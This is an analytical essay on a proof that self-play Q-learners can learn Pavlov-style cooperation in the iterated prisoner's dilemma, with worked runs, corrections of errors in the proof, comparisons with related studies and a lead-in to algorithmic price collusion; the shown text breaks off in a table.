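# The proof that self-play Q-learners can collude in the iterated prisoner's dilemma

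## The game, the learning rule and the paper's question

In the iterated prisoner's dilemma, two players repeatedly choose whether to cooperate or defect. Economists and computer scientists use the game to study whether programs that only maximise their own reward can learn to stop competing with each other. This matters commercially because many sellers now let software set their prices, and in simulations some pricing programs have learned to keep prices high.

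A simulation can show that learning algorithms collude, but not that they had to. In December 2023, *Q-learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Bertrand, Duque and colleagues, 2023) offered a proof for a simple learning method called Q-learning. Three of the four authors, Quentin Bertrand, Juan Agustin Duque and Gauthier Gidel, work in machine learning. The fourth, Emilio Calvano, is an economist who co-wrote some of the pricing simulations that prompted the work. A second version followed in June 2025, and the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) published the paper that July.

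*Self-Play Q-Learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Bertrand, Duque and colleagues, 2025) proves its result for a program that plays against a copy of itself, with both players acting from a single shared table of learned values. The title of the first version did not include "Self-Play". The word, added by the time of the conference, is important because the proof does not cover two rival programs that each learn on their own.

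### The game

Each player's reward depends on both players' choices. C stands for cooperate and D for defect, with a player's own action first, so DC means that the player defected and the other cooperated. In the paper's experiments, all four rewards depend on a single number g, between 1 and 2, called the incentive to cooperate. The main experiments use g = 1.8.

| Outcome (own action first) | Reward | Reward at g = 1.8 |
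|---|---|---|
| DC | 2 + g | 3.8 |
| CC | 2g | 3.6 |
| DD | 2 | 2 |
| CD | g | 1.8 |

A player who cooperates lowers their own payoff by 2 − g and raises the other player's by g. At g = 1.8, these amounts are 0.2 and 1.8, which makes the dilemma rather mild. Defecting still earns 0.2 more whatever the other player does, so if the game lasts one round, both players defect and get 2 each, although both would get 3.6 if they cooperated. Mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium of the one-round game, meaning the only pair of choices from which neither player gains by changing alone.

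Repeating the game makes other outcomes possible, as long as there is no known last round. In a known last round, neither player has anything to lose by defecting. Both can foresee this, so they have nothing to lose by defecting in the round before it either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. The paper therefore treats the game as infinite and discounts later rewards. With a discount factor γ of 0.6, the value in the main experiments, a reward one round from now counts for 0.6 of its size, a reward two rounds from now for 0.36, and so on. Endless mutual cooperation is then worth 3.6 / (1 − 0.6) = 9, and endless mutual defection is worth 2 / (1 − 0.6) = 5.

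The players remember only the last round. Their two actions in that round form the current state, which is CC, CD, DC or DD. Bertrand and colleagues point out that earlier theory mostly dealt with learners that had no memory at all. Such learners cannot respond to a defection by defecting, so any cooperation they reach cannot depend on the threat of retaliation.

### The learning rule

A Q-learner keeps a running estimate, called a Q-value, of the long-run reward of each action in each state. With four states and two actions that makes eight numbers, and the table that holds them is the Q-table. The learner needs no model of the game or of its opponent. It acts, sees what it earned and which state came next, and corrects one of the eight numbers:

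new Q(s, a) = Q(s, a) + α × [ r + γ × max Q(s′, ·) − Q(s, a) ]

Here s is the state before the round, a is the action the player took, and r is the reward it received. The round leads to a new state s′, and max Q(s′, ·) is the higher of the two Q-values there, which is the learner's current estimate of how well it can do from then on. So r + γ × max Q(s′, ·) is a new estimate of the action's value that combines the observed reward with an estimate already in the table. Subtracting the old Q(s, a) gives the error in the old estimate. The learning rate α, a small positive number, sets the fraction of that error the learner corrects in each update.

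Suppose that α is 0.1, the entry for cooperating after CC is 8, and the entry for defecting after CC is lower. Both players cooperate again. The new estimate is 3.6 + 0.6 × 8 = 8.4, so the error is 0.4 and the entry moves to 8.04. If the players keep cooperating, it rises gradually towards 9, the value of cooperating forever. The other seven entries, however wrong they are, do not change until a player takes the action they describe, and much of the later argument depends on this.

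A player looks up the current state's row in its table and, with probability 1 − ε, takes the action with the higher Q-value. With probability ε, the exploration rate, it takes the other action. At ε = 0 the player never explores.

In self-play, the two players share one table. Suppose player one cooperated and player two defected in the last round. Player one looks up row CD, while player two, who sees the same round as DC, looks up row DC. After both act, the algorithm updates only the entry for player one's state and action, using player one's reward but not player two's.

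The paper therefore has two players but one learner. When an update switches a row from defection to cooperation, it does so for both players at once. After CC or DD, both players read the same row, so without exploration they must make the same choice. If one player starts to cooperate after DD, the other does too, and each earns 3.6. If each player had its own table, the first to switch could cooperate alone, earning 1.8 while the other earned 3.8.

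### Which strategies can last

The preferred actions in the rows of a Q-table make up a strategy. A strategy has one action for each of four states, so there are sixteen possible strategies, four of which matter for the proof.

| Strategy | After DD | After CC | After CD | After DC | Two such players, starting from DD | Fixed point? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always defect | D | D | D | D | defect forever | yes |
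| Lose-shift | C | D | D | D | alternate between CC and DD | no |
| Grim trigger | D | C | D | D | defect forever | yes |
| Pavlov | C | C | D | D | cooperate forever | yes |

Pavlov, also known as win-stay, lose-shift, cooperates whenever both players did the same thing in the last round. A fixed point is a Q-table that learning leaves unchanged on average when both players act on it. This requires the table's strategy to be a best reply to itself. If another action earned more against a copy of the strategy, a learner that tried it often enough would raise its Q-value above that of the action the strategy currently picks, and the strategy would change.

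Always defect passes at any discount factor. At 0.6, for example, defecting against a constant defector is worth 5 in every state and cooperating once is worth 1.8 + 0.6 × 5 = 4.8, so defection keeps the higher value in the table.

For the rest of the list, Bertrand and colleagues rely on *Symmetric equilibrium of multi-agent reinforcement learning in repeated prisoner's dilemma* by Usui and Ueda (2021), which checks each of the sixteen strategies. Its players take turns rather than learning through self-play. Each works out the best reply to the other's current strategy while the other keeps its strategy fixed. The resting points are the same as for self-play without exploration, because in both cases a strategy shared by both players must be a best reply to itself. Usui and Ueda found that only always defect, grim trigger and Pavlov meet this requirement over a range of discount factors.

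Lose-shift fails for an instructive reason. After DD, a lose-shift player cooperates. If the other player cooperates too, both get 3.6, the state is CC, and both defect in the next round. If the other player defects instead, it gets 3.8, and its opponent defects in the next round just the same. The deviator pockets 0.2 and pays nothing for it later. (A sentence early in the paper lists lose-shift among the fixed points. The paper's own summary table marks it as not one, and the table is right.)

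Tit-for-tat, which copies the other player's last move and is probably the most famous strategy for this game, fails as well. Suppose both players use it, and one has just cooperated while the other defected. The player who cooperated now expects the opponent to cooperate next. Retaliating, as tit-for-tat requires, earns 3.8, then 1.8, then 3.8 again, as the two players take turns defecting, which is worth about 7.6 at γ = 0.6. Cooperating instead restores mutual cooperation at once and is worth 9. A learner facing tit-for-tat would therefore learn not to retaliate, and its own strategy would no longer be tit-for-tat. The one exception in Usui and Ueda's analysis is when the two actions are worth exactly the same, which with the payoffs above happens only at γ = 1/9.

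The three surviving strategies are also subgame-perfect equilibria, provided that γ is high enough for grim trigger and Pavlov. Neither player gains by deviating, whatever has happened before, so a player would want to carry out any threat in the strategy. But knowing the fixed points is not enough to predict which one a learner will reach. A learner that starts out always defecting could do so forever, but the paper's theorems give starting values from which it moves to Pavlov.

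### Why Pavlov deters defection

Suppose both players follow Pavlov and have been cooperating, and one of them defects. The deviator gets 3.8 instead of 3.6, a gain of 0.2. Because the two players acted differently, both defect in the next round, and the deviator gets 2 instead of 3.6. That loss of 1.6, discounted by one round, is 0.6 × 1.6 = 0.96. Since both players have now acted the same way, they go back to cooperating. The deviation therefore lowers the deviator's total discounted reward by 0.96 − 0.2 = 0.76.

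The same calculation gives the whole Pavlov table at these settings, ignoring exploration. After CC or DD, cooperating is worth 9 and defecting 8.24. After CD or DC, defecting is worth 7.4 and cooperating 6.24, because the other player is about to defect. Defecting too earns 2 immediately and returns both players to cooperation in the next round, while cooperating earns 1.8 and delays that return by a round.

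In general the discounted loss has to exceed the gain, and so the condition is

γ > (DC − CC) / (CC − DD)

where the letters stand for the rewards. Here that is 0.2 / 1.6 = 0.125, and γ = 0.6 clears it comfortably. It would be a mistake to think that any prisoner's dilemma allows this, though. Pavlov's whole deterrent is one round of mutual defection, and one round may not be enough. In the paper's own family of payoffs the threshold falls below 1 only when g is above 4/3. With the rewards 5, 3, 1 and 0 that many textbooks use, the threshold is exactly 1, so no discount factor below 1 will do. Grim trigger, after which two players who have once fallen out defect forever, gets by with less patience: its threshold is (DC − CC) / (DC − DD), which is about 0.111 for the paper's payoffs and 0.5 for the textbook ones.

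The paper contains a misprint here. Proposition 2.2 states the condition correctly, but the next sentence, which adopts it as an assumption for the rest of the paper, has DC − DD in the numerator. Because DC is larger than CC, that fraction is always above 1 (it is 1.125 at g = 1.8), so no discount factor below 1 could satisfy the condition. The correct form appears again in an appendix, in the proof that Pavlov is subgame-perfect, and the results do not depend on the misprint.

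Pavlov also remains a fixed point only if exploration is rare, because stray defections make the other player's behaviour less dependable, which weakens the threat. For g = 1.8 and γ = 0.6, the paper's equations give the advantage of cooperating over defecting after CC as 0.6 × (1 − 2ε) × (1.6 − 3.6ε) − 0.2. With no exploration, this is the 0.76 found above. It falls to about 0.4 at ε = 0.1 and reaches zero near ε = 0.26, above which Pavlov is no longer a fixed point.

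### What counts as collusion

Bertrand and colleagues call any strategy other than always defect "collusive", so the term covers fifteen of the sixteen strategies. Always cooperate qualifies, although it contains no threat and anyone can exploit it. Grim trigger qualifies even when play starts from DD, where two grim-trigger players defect forever, just as two constant defectors would. Lose-shift also qualifies, although two players using it both defect in every other round.

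Economists usually use "collusion" in a narrower sense, which the paper's introduction describes. Sellers keep prices high because each expects retaliation if it undercuts, and retaliating would then be in the other side's interest. Pavlov meets this stricter standard whenever γ is above the threshold. Lose-shift never meets it, because a player who defects against it loses nothing in the next round.

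## How the proof works

The paper's two main theorems cover players who never explore (Theorem 3.2) and players who explore now and then (Theorem 3.3). In both, the players share one Q-table, start in state DD, and begin with defection ranked above cooperation in every row. Below, Q(DD, C) means the table's estimate for cooperating after DD, and likewise for the other entries.

Without exploration, nothing in the game is random, so the initial Q-table determines everything that follows. Bertrand and colleagues state their conditions on that Q-table in Assumption 3.1. In the middle column, CC and DD stand for rewards when they appear on their own.

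| What the assumption requires | In symbols | At g = 1.8, γ = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Lower limit on Q(DD, C) | DD / (1 − γ) | above 5 |
| Upper limit on Q(DD, C) | CC / (1 − γ) − (CC − DD) / (1 − γ²) | below 6.5 |
| Lower limit on Q(CC, C) | the same expression | above 6.5 |
| Upper limit on Q(CC, C) | CC / (1 − γ) | below 9 |
| Limit on Q(DD, D) | Q(DD, D) < Q(CC, C) | the same |

Endless mutual defection is worth 5, and endless mutual cooperation is worth 9. Defecting after mutual cooperation (CC) is worth 6.5 when both players use lose-shift, because each then earns 2, 3.6, 2, 3.6 and so on.

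The paper calls such a table "optimistic", which usually means that the starting values are above the true ones, but the word only partly fits here. Q(DD, C) has to be higher than anything cooperation could earn against a constant defector, but Q(CC, C) has to be lower than the 9 that cooperation turns out to be worth.

### A run without exploration

For example, suppose the learning rate is 0.1 and the starting table meets the assumption, with Q(DD, D) = 7, Q(DD, C) = 6, Q(CC, D) = 8 and Q(CC, C) = 7.5. In the CD and DC rows, defection only needs to rank higher than cooperation.

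| After round | What the players have just done | Q(DD, D) | Q(DD, C) | Q(CC, D) | Q(CC, C) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | | 7 | 6 | 8 | 7.5 |
| 17 | defected 17 times | 5.999 | 6 | 8 | 7.5 |
| 19 | cooperated, then defected | 5.999 | 6.240 | 7.774 | 7.5 |
| 21 | cooperated, then defected | 5.999 | 6.442 | 7.584 | 7.5 |
| 23 | cooperated, then defected | 5.999 | 6.613 | 7.422 | 7.5 |
| 25 | cooperated twice | 5.999 | 6.762 | 7.422 | 7.56 |

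In the first phase both players defect, the state stays DD, and only Q(DD, D) changes. It starts at 7, which is too high because defecting forever is worth only 5, and each round removes 4% of the excess. After t rounds it is 5 + 2 × 0.96^t, which drops below 6 at round 17. Cooperation after DD then ranks higher, since its estimate is still 6 because neither player has tried it.

The table's strategy is now lose-shift, and the second phase begins. The players alternate between CC and DD, and the learner updates Q(DD, C) and Q(CC, D) in turn. If this went on forever, Q(DD, C) would settle at 7.5 and Q(CC, D) at 6.5. But Q(CC, C) stays at 7.5 because the learner doesn't update it in this phase, and Q(CC, D), which starts at 8, takes three cycles to fall below it.

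From round 24 on, the players cooperate after both DD and CC, and the table's strategy is Pavlov. Only Q(CC, C) changes after round 24, and it climbs towards 9. The upper limit in the assumption matters because if Q(CC, C) had started above 9, it would have fallen towards 9 and might have dropped back below Q(CC, D).

A lemma in the appendix rules out the only other way out of lose-shift, a return to always defect. That would happen if Q(DD, C) fell below Q(DD, D) during the second phase. As long as the players still defect after CC, Q(CC, D) is above 7.5, so each update pulls Q(DD, C) towards a target of at least 3.6 + 0.6 × 7.5 = 8.1, well above Q(DD, D). The same argument works for any Q(CC, C) below 9, if Q(DD, D) is lower than Q(CC, C).

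The whole process takes a number of rounds proportional to 1/α. For example, the first phase lasts 17 rounds with α = 0.1 and 173 rounds with α = 0.01.

### Which conditions are necessary

If Q(DD, C) starts at 4.9 instead of 6, Q(DD, D) still falls towards 5 but never reaches 4.9, so the players defect forever. The other entries make no difference, because the players never leave DD. The first condition is therefore both necessary and sufficient for the players to leave always defect, provided they start there and do not explore.

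The players who escape in Theorem 3.2 defect in every state at first, but long experience of mutual defection would not have produced their Q-value estimates. The theorem does not cover a learner that has fully learned to defect. Such a learner is stuck, because Q(DD, C) is only 4.8 at the fixed point of always defect.

If Q(DD, C) is set back to 6 and Q(CC, C) is lowered from 7.5 to 6.4, the players still reach lose-shift. But Q(CC, D) now approaches 6.5 from above, so it never falls below 6.4, and the players alternate between CC and DD forever. In another run, shown on Bertrand and colleagues' ICML slides, the only condition met was that Q(DD, C) be above 5, and the players switched back and forth between lose-shift and always defect. In the proof, the lemma rules out that return to always defect.

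The learner can achieve Pavlov even if part of the assumption fails, although Bertrand and colleagues write in a figure caption that it does not. For example, if Q(CC, C) stays at 6.4 but Q(CC, D) starts at 6.6 and Q(DD, C) at 5.5, the low value of Q(DD, C) lowers Q(CC, D) to 6.482 after one cycle and 6.387 after two. Q(CC, D) is then below Q(CC, C), so the players cooperate from then on.

For programs whose initial values nobody can set directly, such as neural networks, the paper proposes a start that breaks the assumption. The learner first trains with ε = 1/2, so that both players act at random. At g = 1.8 and γ = 0.6, the fixed point of this training has 7.25 for defection and 7.05 for cooperation in every row. Two conditions then fail, because Q(DD, C) is above its limit of 6.5 and Q(DD, D) is above Q(CC, C). With exploration then switched off and α = 0.1, the table still reaches Pavlov,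 after three rounds of defection and three cycles.

Apart from the lower limit on Q(DD, C), the conditions are sufficient but not necessary. One is redundant because, if Q(DD, C) starts below 6.5, Q(DD, D) must also be below 6.5 when the second phase begins, whatever its initial value, which is all the lemma requires.

### Adding exploration

With exploration, the same starting table can lead to different runs. Theorem 3.3 keeps Assumption 3.1 and the start in DD. It requires ε to be small enough for Pavlov to be a fixed point, and it requires

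α ≤ C × log(1/ε) / log(1/δ)

where C is a constant and δ is the chance of failure one is willing to accept. The theorem then guarantees, with probability 1 − δ, that the learner reaches Pavlov or lose-shift within a number of rounds proportional to 1/α.

The idea of the proof is that a few exploratory rounds, meaning rounds in which at least one player explores, cannot do much harm. Each round is exploratory with probability 2ε − ε². Lemma 3.4 applies when at most k of the first T rounds are exploratory.

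An exploratory round can take the players out of DD. If neither explores in the next round, both defect and return to DD. Each exploratory round therefore causes at most two updates to entries other than Q(DD, D). A single update changes an entry by at most α times the gap between the highest and lowest rewards, divided by 1 − γ. Here that is α × 2 / 0.4 = 5α, as long as the starting values lie between 4.5 and 9.5, the lowest and highest possible total discounted rewards. Over all k exploratory rounds, each of these entries changes by at most 10kα.

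In the worst case, the two entries of a row move towards each other and defection's lead in that row shrinks by 20kα. In the table from the worked run, defection leads by 0.5 in the CC row. If it leads by at least as much in the CD and DC rows, all three rows keep favouring defection as long as 20kα is below 0.5. Meanwhile, Q(DD, D) gets at least T − 2k ordinary updates and falls much as it did without exploration. If T is large enough, Q(DD, D) ends up below Q(DD, C) even after the worst possible disturbance from k exploratory rounds, and the table has reached lose-shift.

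At α = 0.1, this argument works only if there are no exploratory rounds, since even one could wipe out a lead of 0.5. At α = 0.01, it works with up to two exploratory rounds in a first phase that lasts up to 305 rounds by the worst-case estimate. As α shrinks further, both numbers grow in proportion to 1/α, so the allowable share of exploratory rounds stays at about 0.7%. The actual share tends toward 2ε as the phase gets longer. So ε has to be small enough to keep 2ε below the allowable share, and α has to be small enough to make the phase so long that the actual share is likely to be close to 2ε.

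The second half of the argument, from lose-shift to Pavlov, is much less complete. The appendix bounds the changes to the table in a similar way and then lists cases. Either Q(CC, D) falls below Q(CC, C) and the table reaches Pavlov, or exploration sends it back to always defect and the process starts again, perhaps from a better position. In the last case, the table prescribes cooperation after CC and defection in the other three rows, which is grim trigger. Bertrand and colleagues do not work out how likely each case is or how many times the table might return to always defect.

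The theorem's wording allows for this, because its conclusion is "Pavlov or lose-shift", and the Q-table reaches lose-shift first. The first half of the proof is therefore enough to prove the theorem as worded. A stronger claim, that the Q-table reaches Pavlov with high probability, appears in the paper's sentence after the theorem and on the slides, but the appendix does not prove it. This matters because lose-shift does not deter defection. The theorem also does not guarantee that the Q-table stays at either strategy after reaching it.

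### Errors in the proof

Inequality (87) in the appendix is supposed to limit the number of exploratory rounds, but it says that k must be larger than a certain quantity. The line before it shows that k must be smaller, and that α is missing from the denominator. The correct condition is

k < (1 − γ) × ΔQ / (4 × α × Δr)

where ΔQ is defection's smallest lead in the CC, CD and DC rows of the starting table, and Δr is the gap between the highest and lowest rewards. The statement of Lemma 3.4 has the inequality the right way round, but with a 2 where its proof gives a 4. Neither slip damages the argument. Correcting them halves the number of exploratory rounds it can tolerate, and the rest goes through with a different constant.

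The constant C in Theorem 3.3 is a bigger problem. According to the theorem, C does not depend on the discount factor, the learning rate, the rewards or the starting values. But the proof builds C from k, and the limit on k depends on all four. The learning rate cancels out because both k and T grow as 1/α, but the other three remain. A single C therefore does not work for every starting table, since a table in which defection leads only narrowly needs a smaller one.

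The theorem's condition also omits a limit on ε that the proof needs. The proof bounds the chance of more than k exploratory rounds by 2^T × (2ε)^(k+1). This bound is valid but extremely loose, because 2^T grows so quickly. Keeping it small requires a limit on ε, however small α is. For the worked table, T is about 140 times k when α is small, so ε would have to be below 10^−42.

The looseness is only in the estimate, not in the underlying idea. When α = 0.01 and ε = 0.001, the paper's bound on the chance of more than two exploratory rounds in 305 is vastly greater than 1, which makes it useless. The actual chance is about 2.4%. With a standard binomial tail bound instead, the first half of the proof works for the worked table whenever ε is below roughly 0.35% and α is small enough, and the condition on α keeps much the same form. The paper does not make this repair, which needs no new ideas.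 Filling in the step from lose-shift to Pavlov would take more work.

### Where the punishment comes from

In the run above, the players learn to cooperate after CC and DD, as Pavlov does, but they never learn Pavlov's punishment, which is to defect after CD and DC.

Without exploration, the two players always act alike, so CD and DC never occur and the four entries in those rows never change. Pavlov defects in those states only because the starting values favoured defection there. If they had favoured cooperation instead, with the rest of the table the same, the run would have been identical but would have ended with a strategy that cooperates in every state, which any opponent could exploit.

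The rewards for defecting against a cooperator and for cooperating against a defector do not affect the run either, and neither appears in Assumption 3.1. If the reward for defecting against a cooperator were 5 instead of 3.8, the game would still be a prisoner's dilemma, but Pavlov would no longer be a fixed point at γ = 0.6. The run without exploration would still be identical, because the low value of Q(CC, D) comes entirely from rounds in which both players defected and received 2 each. Theorem 3.2 assumes that γ is high enough for Pavlov to be a fixed point, but its proof does not use this assumption.

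Exploration brings the players into CD and DC, but the proof of Theorem 3.3 shows only that the Q-values in those states cannot change much in the time available. Defection keeps the higher Q-value there because it started with it, and the proof does not show that experience would lead to the same ranking.

Arguably, whether the punishment lasts matters more than how it arose. Pavlov is a fixed point when exploration is rare, and without exploration it is also a subgame-perfect equilibrium. Once the rest of the table has settled at its Pavlov values, updates after CD and DC favour defection there, so further learning would, on average, reinforce the punishment. The all-cooperating table is not stable in this way, because a learner that explores would eventually learn that defecting against it yields a higher payoff.

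This is a good reason to take seriously the idea that learning can settle on Pavlov, but it does not fill the gap in the proof. A fixed point is stable on average, while a learner with a constant learning rate keeps reacting to individual rounds, and an unlucky series could still push its table into another strategy. The reply also applies only to tables that already punish. Neither theorem covers a learner that starts without the punishing half of Pavlov and has to discover it.

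## Simulations, and what changes when each player learns separately

In their main simulation, Bertrand and colleagues measured how often cooperation emerged at different learning rates α and exploration rates ε. For each pair, they ran the shared-table algorithm 100 times from an optimistic start, for 2,000 rounds each time. Cooperation was more frequent when both rates were small, which fits Theorem 3.3, and it never appeared at ε = 0.2. Bertrand and colleagues do not say which strategies they counted as cooperative, so the counts may include lose-shift, which they also call cooperative in Theorem 3.3.

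Bertrand and colleagues explain the absence of cooperation at ε = 0.2 by saying that Pavlov is no longer a fixed point there. Their own equations contradict this, because in them Pavlov remains a fixed point until ε reaches about 0.255. (The last line of the derivation in the appendix has "+ g" where the line before it gives g − 2. The misprinted version favours cooperation at every exploration rate the paper allows, so it does not support the explanation either.)

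A likelier explanation is that frequent exploration makes the starting values less optimistic. At ε = 0.2, a constant defector meets a cooperating opponent in one round out of five, which raises the value of always defecting from 5 to 5.9. The players also try cooperation after DD much more often, and cooperating there is worth only 5.7 against a mostly defecting opponent. A starting value of 6 for Q(DD, C), as in the run without exploration, is then barely optimistic, and it falls with experience.

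The appendix also varies g from 1.75 to 1.9, and the players learn to cooperate sooner when g is higher. The main text cites this as evidence that the results for α and ε hold at other values of g, but the appendix runs have no exploration. At γ = 0.6, Pavlov is a fixed point whenever g is above about 1.45, so the harder cases, with g between about 1.45 and 1.75, remain untested.

### A neural network that learns to punish

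Bertrand and colleagues also replaced the Q-table with a small neural network, as in deep Q-learning. The network takes the state as input and outputs the two Q-values. It has two layers, with 32 hidden units, and learns from batches of 16,384 examples. They first trained it against a player that acted at random, and it learned to defect in every state. It then played against itself while ε fell from 0.5 to 0.01.

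The network began to cooperate first after CD, then after DD, and then after CC. Around iteration 6,000 it relearned to defect after CD, which completed the Pavlov strategy. The table learner never learns this part of Pavlov from experience.

Just before the last step, a player who had cooperated against a defector would cooperate again, and the defector would defect again. If neither explored, this would continue forever, and the exploited player would earn 1.8 in every round, for a discounted total of 4.5 at γ = 0.6. Defecting instead is worth 7.4, as in the Pavlov table, because it brings both players back to cooperation. A learner that explores enough to compare the two actions should therefore start to retaliate.

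This experiment is better evidence than the theorems that learning can produce a punishment, but the paper shows only five runs of one kind of network, although its abstract claims robustness across "a broader class of deep learning algorithms". The paper also describes the setup inconsistently. The text gives 500 iterations of initial training and γ = 0.6, while the table of settings in the appendix gives 600 and 0.8. Pavlov is a fixed point at either discount factor when exploration is rare, so the discrepancy matters more for replication than for the experiment's conclusion. The network, like the tabular Q-learner, played against itself.

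### Two tables instead of one

Bertrand and colleagues call self-play the major limitation of their analysis and say that the proofs currently depend on it. In their lay summary for ICML, they describe "two AI agents" that learn to cooperate, but don't mention that the two share everything they learn.

Separate tables make no difference if two players start in DD with identical tables and settings and neither explores. The players make the same choices, receive the same rewards and update the same entries by the same amounts, so their tables stay identical and Theorem 3.2 applies unchanged. Two companies' pricing programs would hardly ever match this closely.

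Suppose instead that player one starts with the table from the previous section's run, where Q(DD, C) is 6, and player two starts with the same table except that its Q(DD, C) is 4.9. After 17 rounds of mutual defection, player one cooperates. Player two defects, so player one earns 1.8 instead of 3.6. If player one's estimate for defecting after CD is 6, the update target for cooperating after DD is 1.8 + 0.6 × 6 = 5.4, and with α = 0.1 its Q(DD, C) falls from 6 to 5.94. This is below its estimate for defecting, 5.999, so it goes back to defecting.

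Player one will try cooperating again when its estimate for defection has fallen slightly more. But player two never cooperates after DD, because its estimate for defection never falls as low as 4.9. As long as both players keep defecting after CD and DC, each of player one's attempts lowers Q(DD, C) further. Once Q(DD, C) is below 5, player one stops trying, and both players defect forever. Even if both are optimistic, they have to try cooperation in the same round to discover that it is worthwhile. With a shared table, they always do so when neither player explores.

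The strategies that two separate learners with one round of memory can both settle on are still Usui and Ueda's three (always defect, grim trigger and Pavlov). In *Equilibrium stability as a driver of cooperation among Q-learners*, Meylahn and Schäfer (2026) also credit this result to Meylahn and Janssen's work on Q-learning with memory one (2022). Separate tables change how the players get to these strategies and how long they stay.

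Bertrand and colleagues cite *Intrinsic fluctuations of reinforcement learning promote cooperation* by Barfuss and Meylahn (2023) as evidence that cooperation can survive without a shared table. They say the separate players in that study keep switching between strategies but cooperate "most of the time", mainly by playing Pavlov. Meylahn and Schäfer add that the study used batched Q-learning, in which a player collects experience over many rounds before each update. The rule in the theorems updates after every round instead.

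### Learning that never settles

Meylahn and Schäfer study separate learners that do update after every round. They keep both α and ε constant, arguing that a program in a changing market has to keep exploring. Such players never settle permanently. Because both explore, any finite sequence of actions has some chance of occurring, so a player may act for a while as if it followed any of the sixteen strategies. If this lasts long enough, its opponent learns the best reply. Meylahn and Schäfer use this argument to prove that, for small enough α, the players keep returning to every pair of strategies in which each is a best reply to some strategy.

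Meylahn and Schäfer predict how much of the time the learners cooperate by comparing how easily random fluctuations can dislodge them from Pavlov and from always defect. For each strategy, they take the Q-table at its fixed point and find the state in which the preferred action has the smallest lead over the other action. A smaller lead is easier to reverse, so the strategy whose smallest lead is larger should last longer.

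Applying this rule to the rewards and discount factor that Bertrand and colleagues use gives the following leads. (Meylahn and Schäfer define ε as the chance of picking an action at random, which makes their ε twice as large. The values here follow Bertrand and colleagues.)

| ε | Smallest lead in Pavlov's table | Smallest lead in always defect's table |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.76 | 0.2 |
| 0.05 | 0.57 | 0.2 |
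| 0.1 | 0.40 | 0.2 |
| 0.167 | 0.20 | 0.2 |
| 0.2 | 0.12 | 0.2 |
| 0.255 | 0 | 0.2 |

The rule therefore predicts that Pavlov will dominate when ε is below about 0.167 and that always defect will dominate when ε is above it. This is another possible reason cooperation is missing at ε = 0.2, where Pavlov is still a fixed point but is easier to dislodge than always defect. However, the rule describes separate learners over very long periods, so it may not explain what happens with a shared table in 2,000 rounds.

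To test the rule, Meylahn and Schäfer simulated 13,680 combinations of rewards, discount factors, learning rates and exploration rates. They ran each combination from ten starting tables for 200 million rounds and checked whether the rule predicted which kind of strategy was in use most of the time. The rule scored about 0.9 on a scale where 1 is perfect and always giving the same answer earns at most 0.5.

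That score depends on a broad definition of cooperation, which counts Pavlov, always cooperate and lose-shift (which Meylahn and Schäfer call anti-grim trigger) as cooperative, even though lose-shift does not deter defection. When Meylahn and Schäfer looked at actions instead of strategies, the rule scored about 0.95 at predicting whether the players spent most of their time in DD, but only 0.6 to 0.7 at predicting whether they spent at least half of it in CC. They conclude that the rule shows where mutual defection stops dominating, which is a weaker claim than predicting full cooperation.

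The proof and the simulations also cover different learning rates. The proof requires the learning rate α to be below a threshold given by a formula. At the simulated discount factors, this threshold is below 0.0004, but the main simulations used learning rates between 0.1 and 0.2. The simulations support the conjecture that the long-run shares of time settle down whatever the starting tables.

Meylahn and Schäfer avoided smaller rates because, when α and ε are both small, the starting values may still matter even after 200 million rounds. Theorem 3.3 applies in this range. The two results are compatible because Bertrand and colleagues describe where a particular start leads within a number of rounds proportional to 1/α, while Meylahn and Schäfer describe what happens after the start no longer matters. They cite the theorem as a result about self-play and do not dispute it.

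*Learning to Charge More* (2025) gives sufficient conditions under which a version of Q-learning with bounded experimentation converges and the firms using it keep choosing prices above the competitive level. These conditions cover a broad class of games, including standard models of price competition, so these results extend beyond the prisoner's dilemma.

### Players without memory

The memoryless players in earlier theory cannot retaliate, because each has only two Q-values, one for cooperating and one for defecting, with no separate values for different outcomes of the last round. An opponent's defection affects such a player's behaviour only by lowering its reward, which gradually changes its Q-values.

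Memoryless players have no cooperative fixed point. Such a player chooses its next action from the same two Q-values whether it cooperates or defects now, so its current action doesn't change the value it assigns to future rounds. Defecting earns 0.2 more in the current round, so a player with accurate estimates would defect.

Their estimates need not be accurate, however. Banchio and Mantegazza show in *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion* that two separate memoryless learners can cooperate most of the time through what they call spontaneous coupling. Suppose γ = 0, so each Q-value estimates only the immediate reward. While both players cooperate, their estimates for cooperation stay near 3.6. Now and then one of them explores and earns 3.8 by defecting, which raises its estimate for defection until it prefers to defect. The other player now earns only 1.8 by cooperating, so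 it soon defects too.

While both players defect, each earns 2, and their estimates for defection fall. Their estimates for cooperation hardly change, because they rarely try it. Eventually cooperation has the higher estimate again, and because both have been earning the same low reward, they switch back at nearly the same time. The cycle then repeats, with phases of random length.

The first phase of Bertrand and colleagues' proof works in much the same way, but players with memory can go on to learn Pavlov, while memoryless players can only repeat the cycle. Bertrand and colleagues describe the memoryless outcome as partial cooperation. It occurs at a point where the two actions have equal Q-values, and they note that it exists only for some values of ε and g.

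Banchio and Mantegazza also show how to prevent collusion. If the algorithm updates its estimates for both actions at the same speed, the estimate for cooperation no longer lags behind, and the players learn to defect. An algorithm could do this by calculating what it would have earned from the action it didn't take.

Learners without memory can keep cooperating if exploration becomes very rare. *Reinforcement Learning in a Prisoner's Dilemma* (Dolgopolov, 2021) proves that they then end up either cooperating or defecting, depending on the learning rate and the rewards. Two players can keep cooperating because they hardly ever defect, so neither finds out that its estimate of the value of defecting is too low. *On mechanism underlying algorithmic collusion* (Xu and Zhao, 2024) also studies the long-run behaviour of memoryless learners.

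Memoryless learners that explore at a constant rate may take a very long time to reach their long-run behaviour. In *Deterministic Model of Incremental Multi-Agent Boltzmann Q-Learning* (2025), players learn separately and pick actions at random, favouring the one with the higher Q-value. Earlier mathematical models predicted that such players would reach a single equilibrium within a few hundred steps. But in simulations, some began to oscillate after millions of steps, and their behaviour depended on their starting Q-values. Runs of 2,000 rounds, like those of Bertrand and colleagues, would be too short to reveal similar late changes in players with memory.

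## What the result says about price collusion and today's AI agents

The prisoner's dilemma can model a market with two sellers of similar products, each choosing between a high price and a low one. Charging the high price is cooperating, and charging the low price is defecting. *Artificial Collusion* (den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel, 2022) describes a standard model market in which each unit costs 1 to make. Sellers who compete charge 1.47 each, while a monopolist who owned both products would charge 1.93 for each. If these are the only two prices allowed, the model's demand formula gives the following profits per period.

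| Own price | Rival's price | Outcome | Profit |
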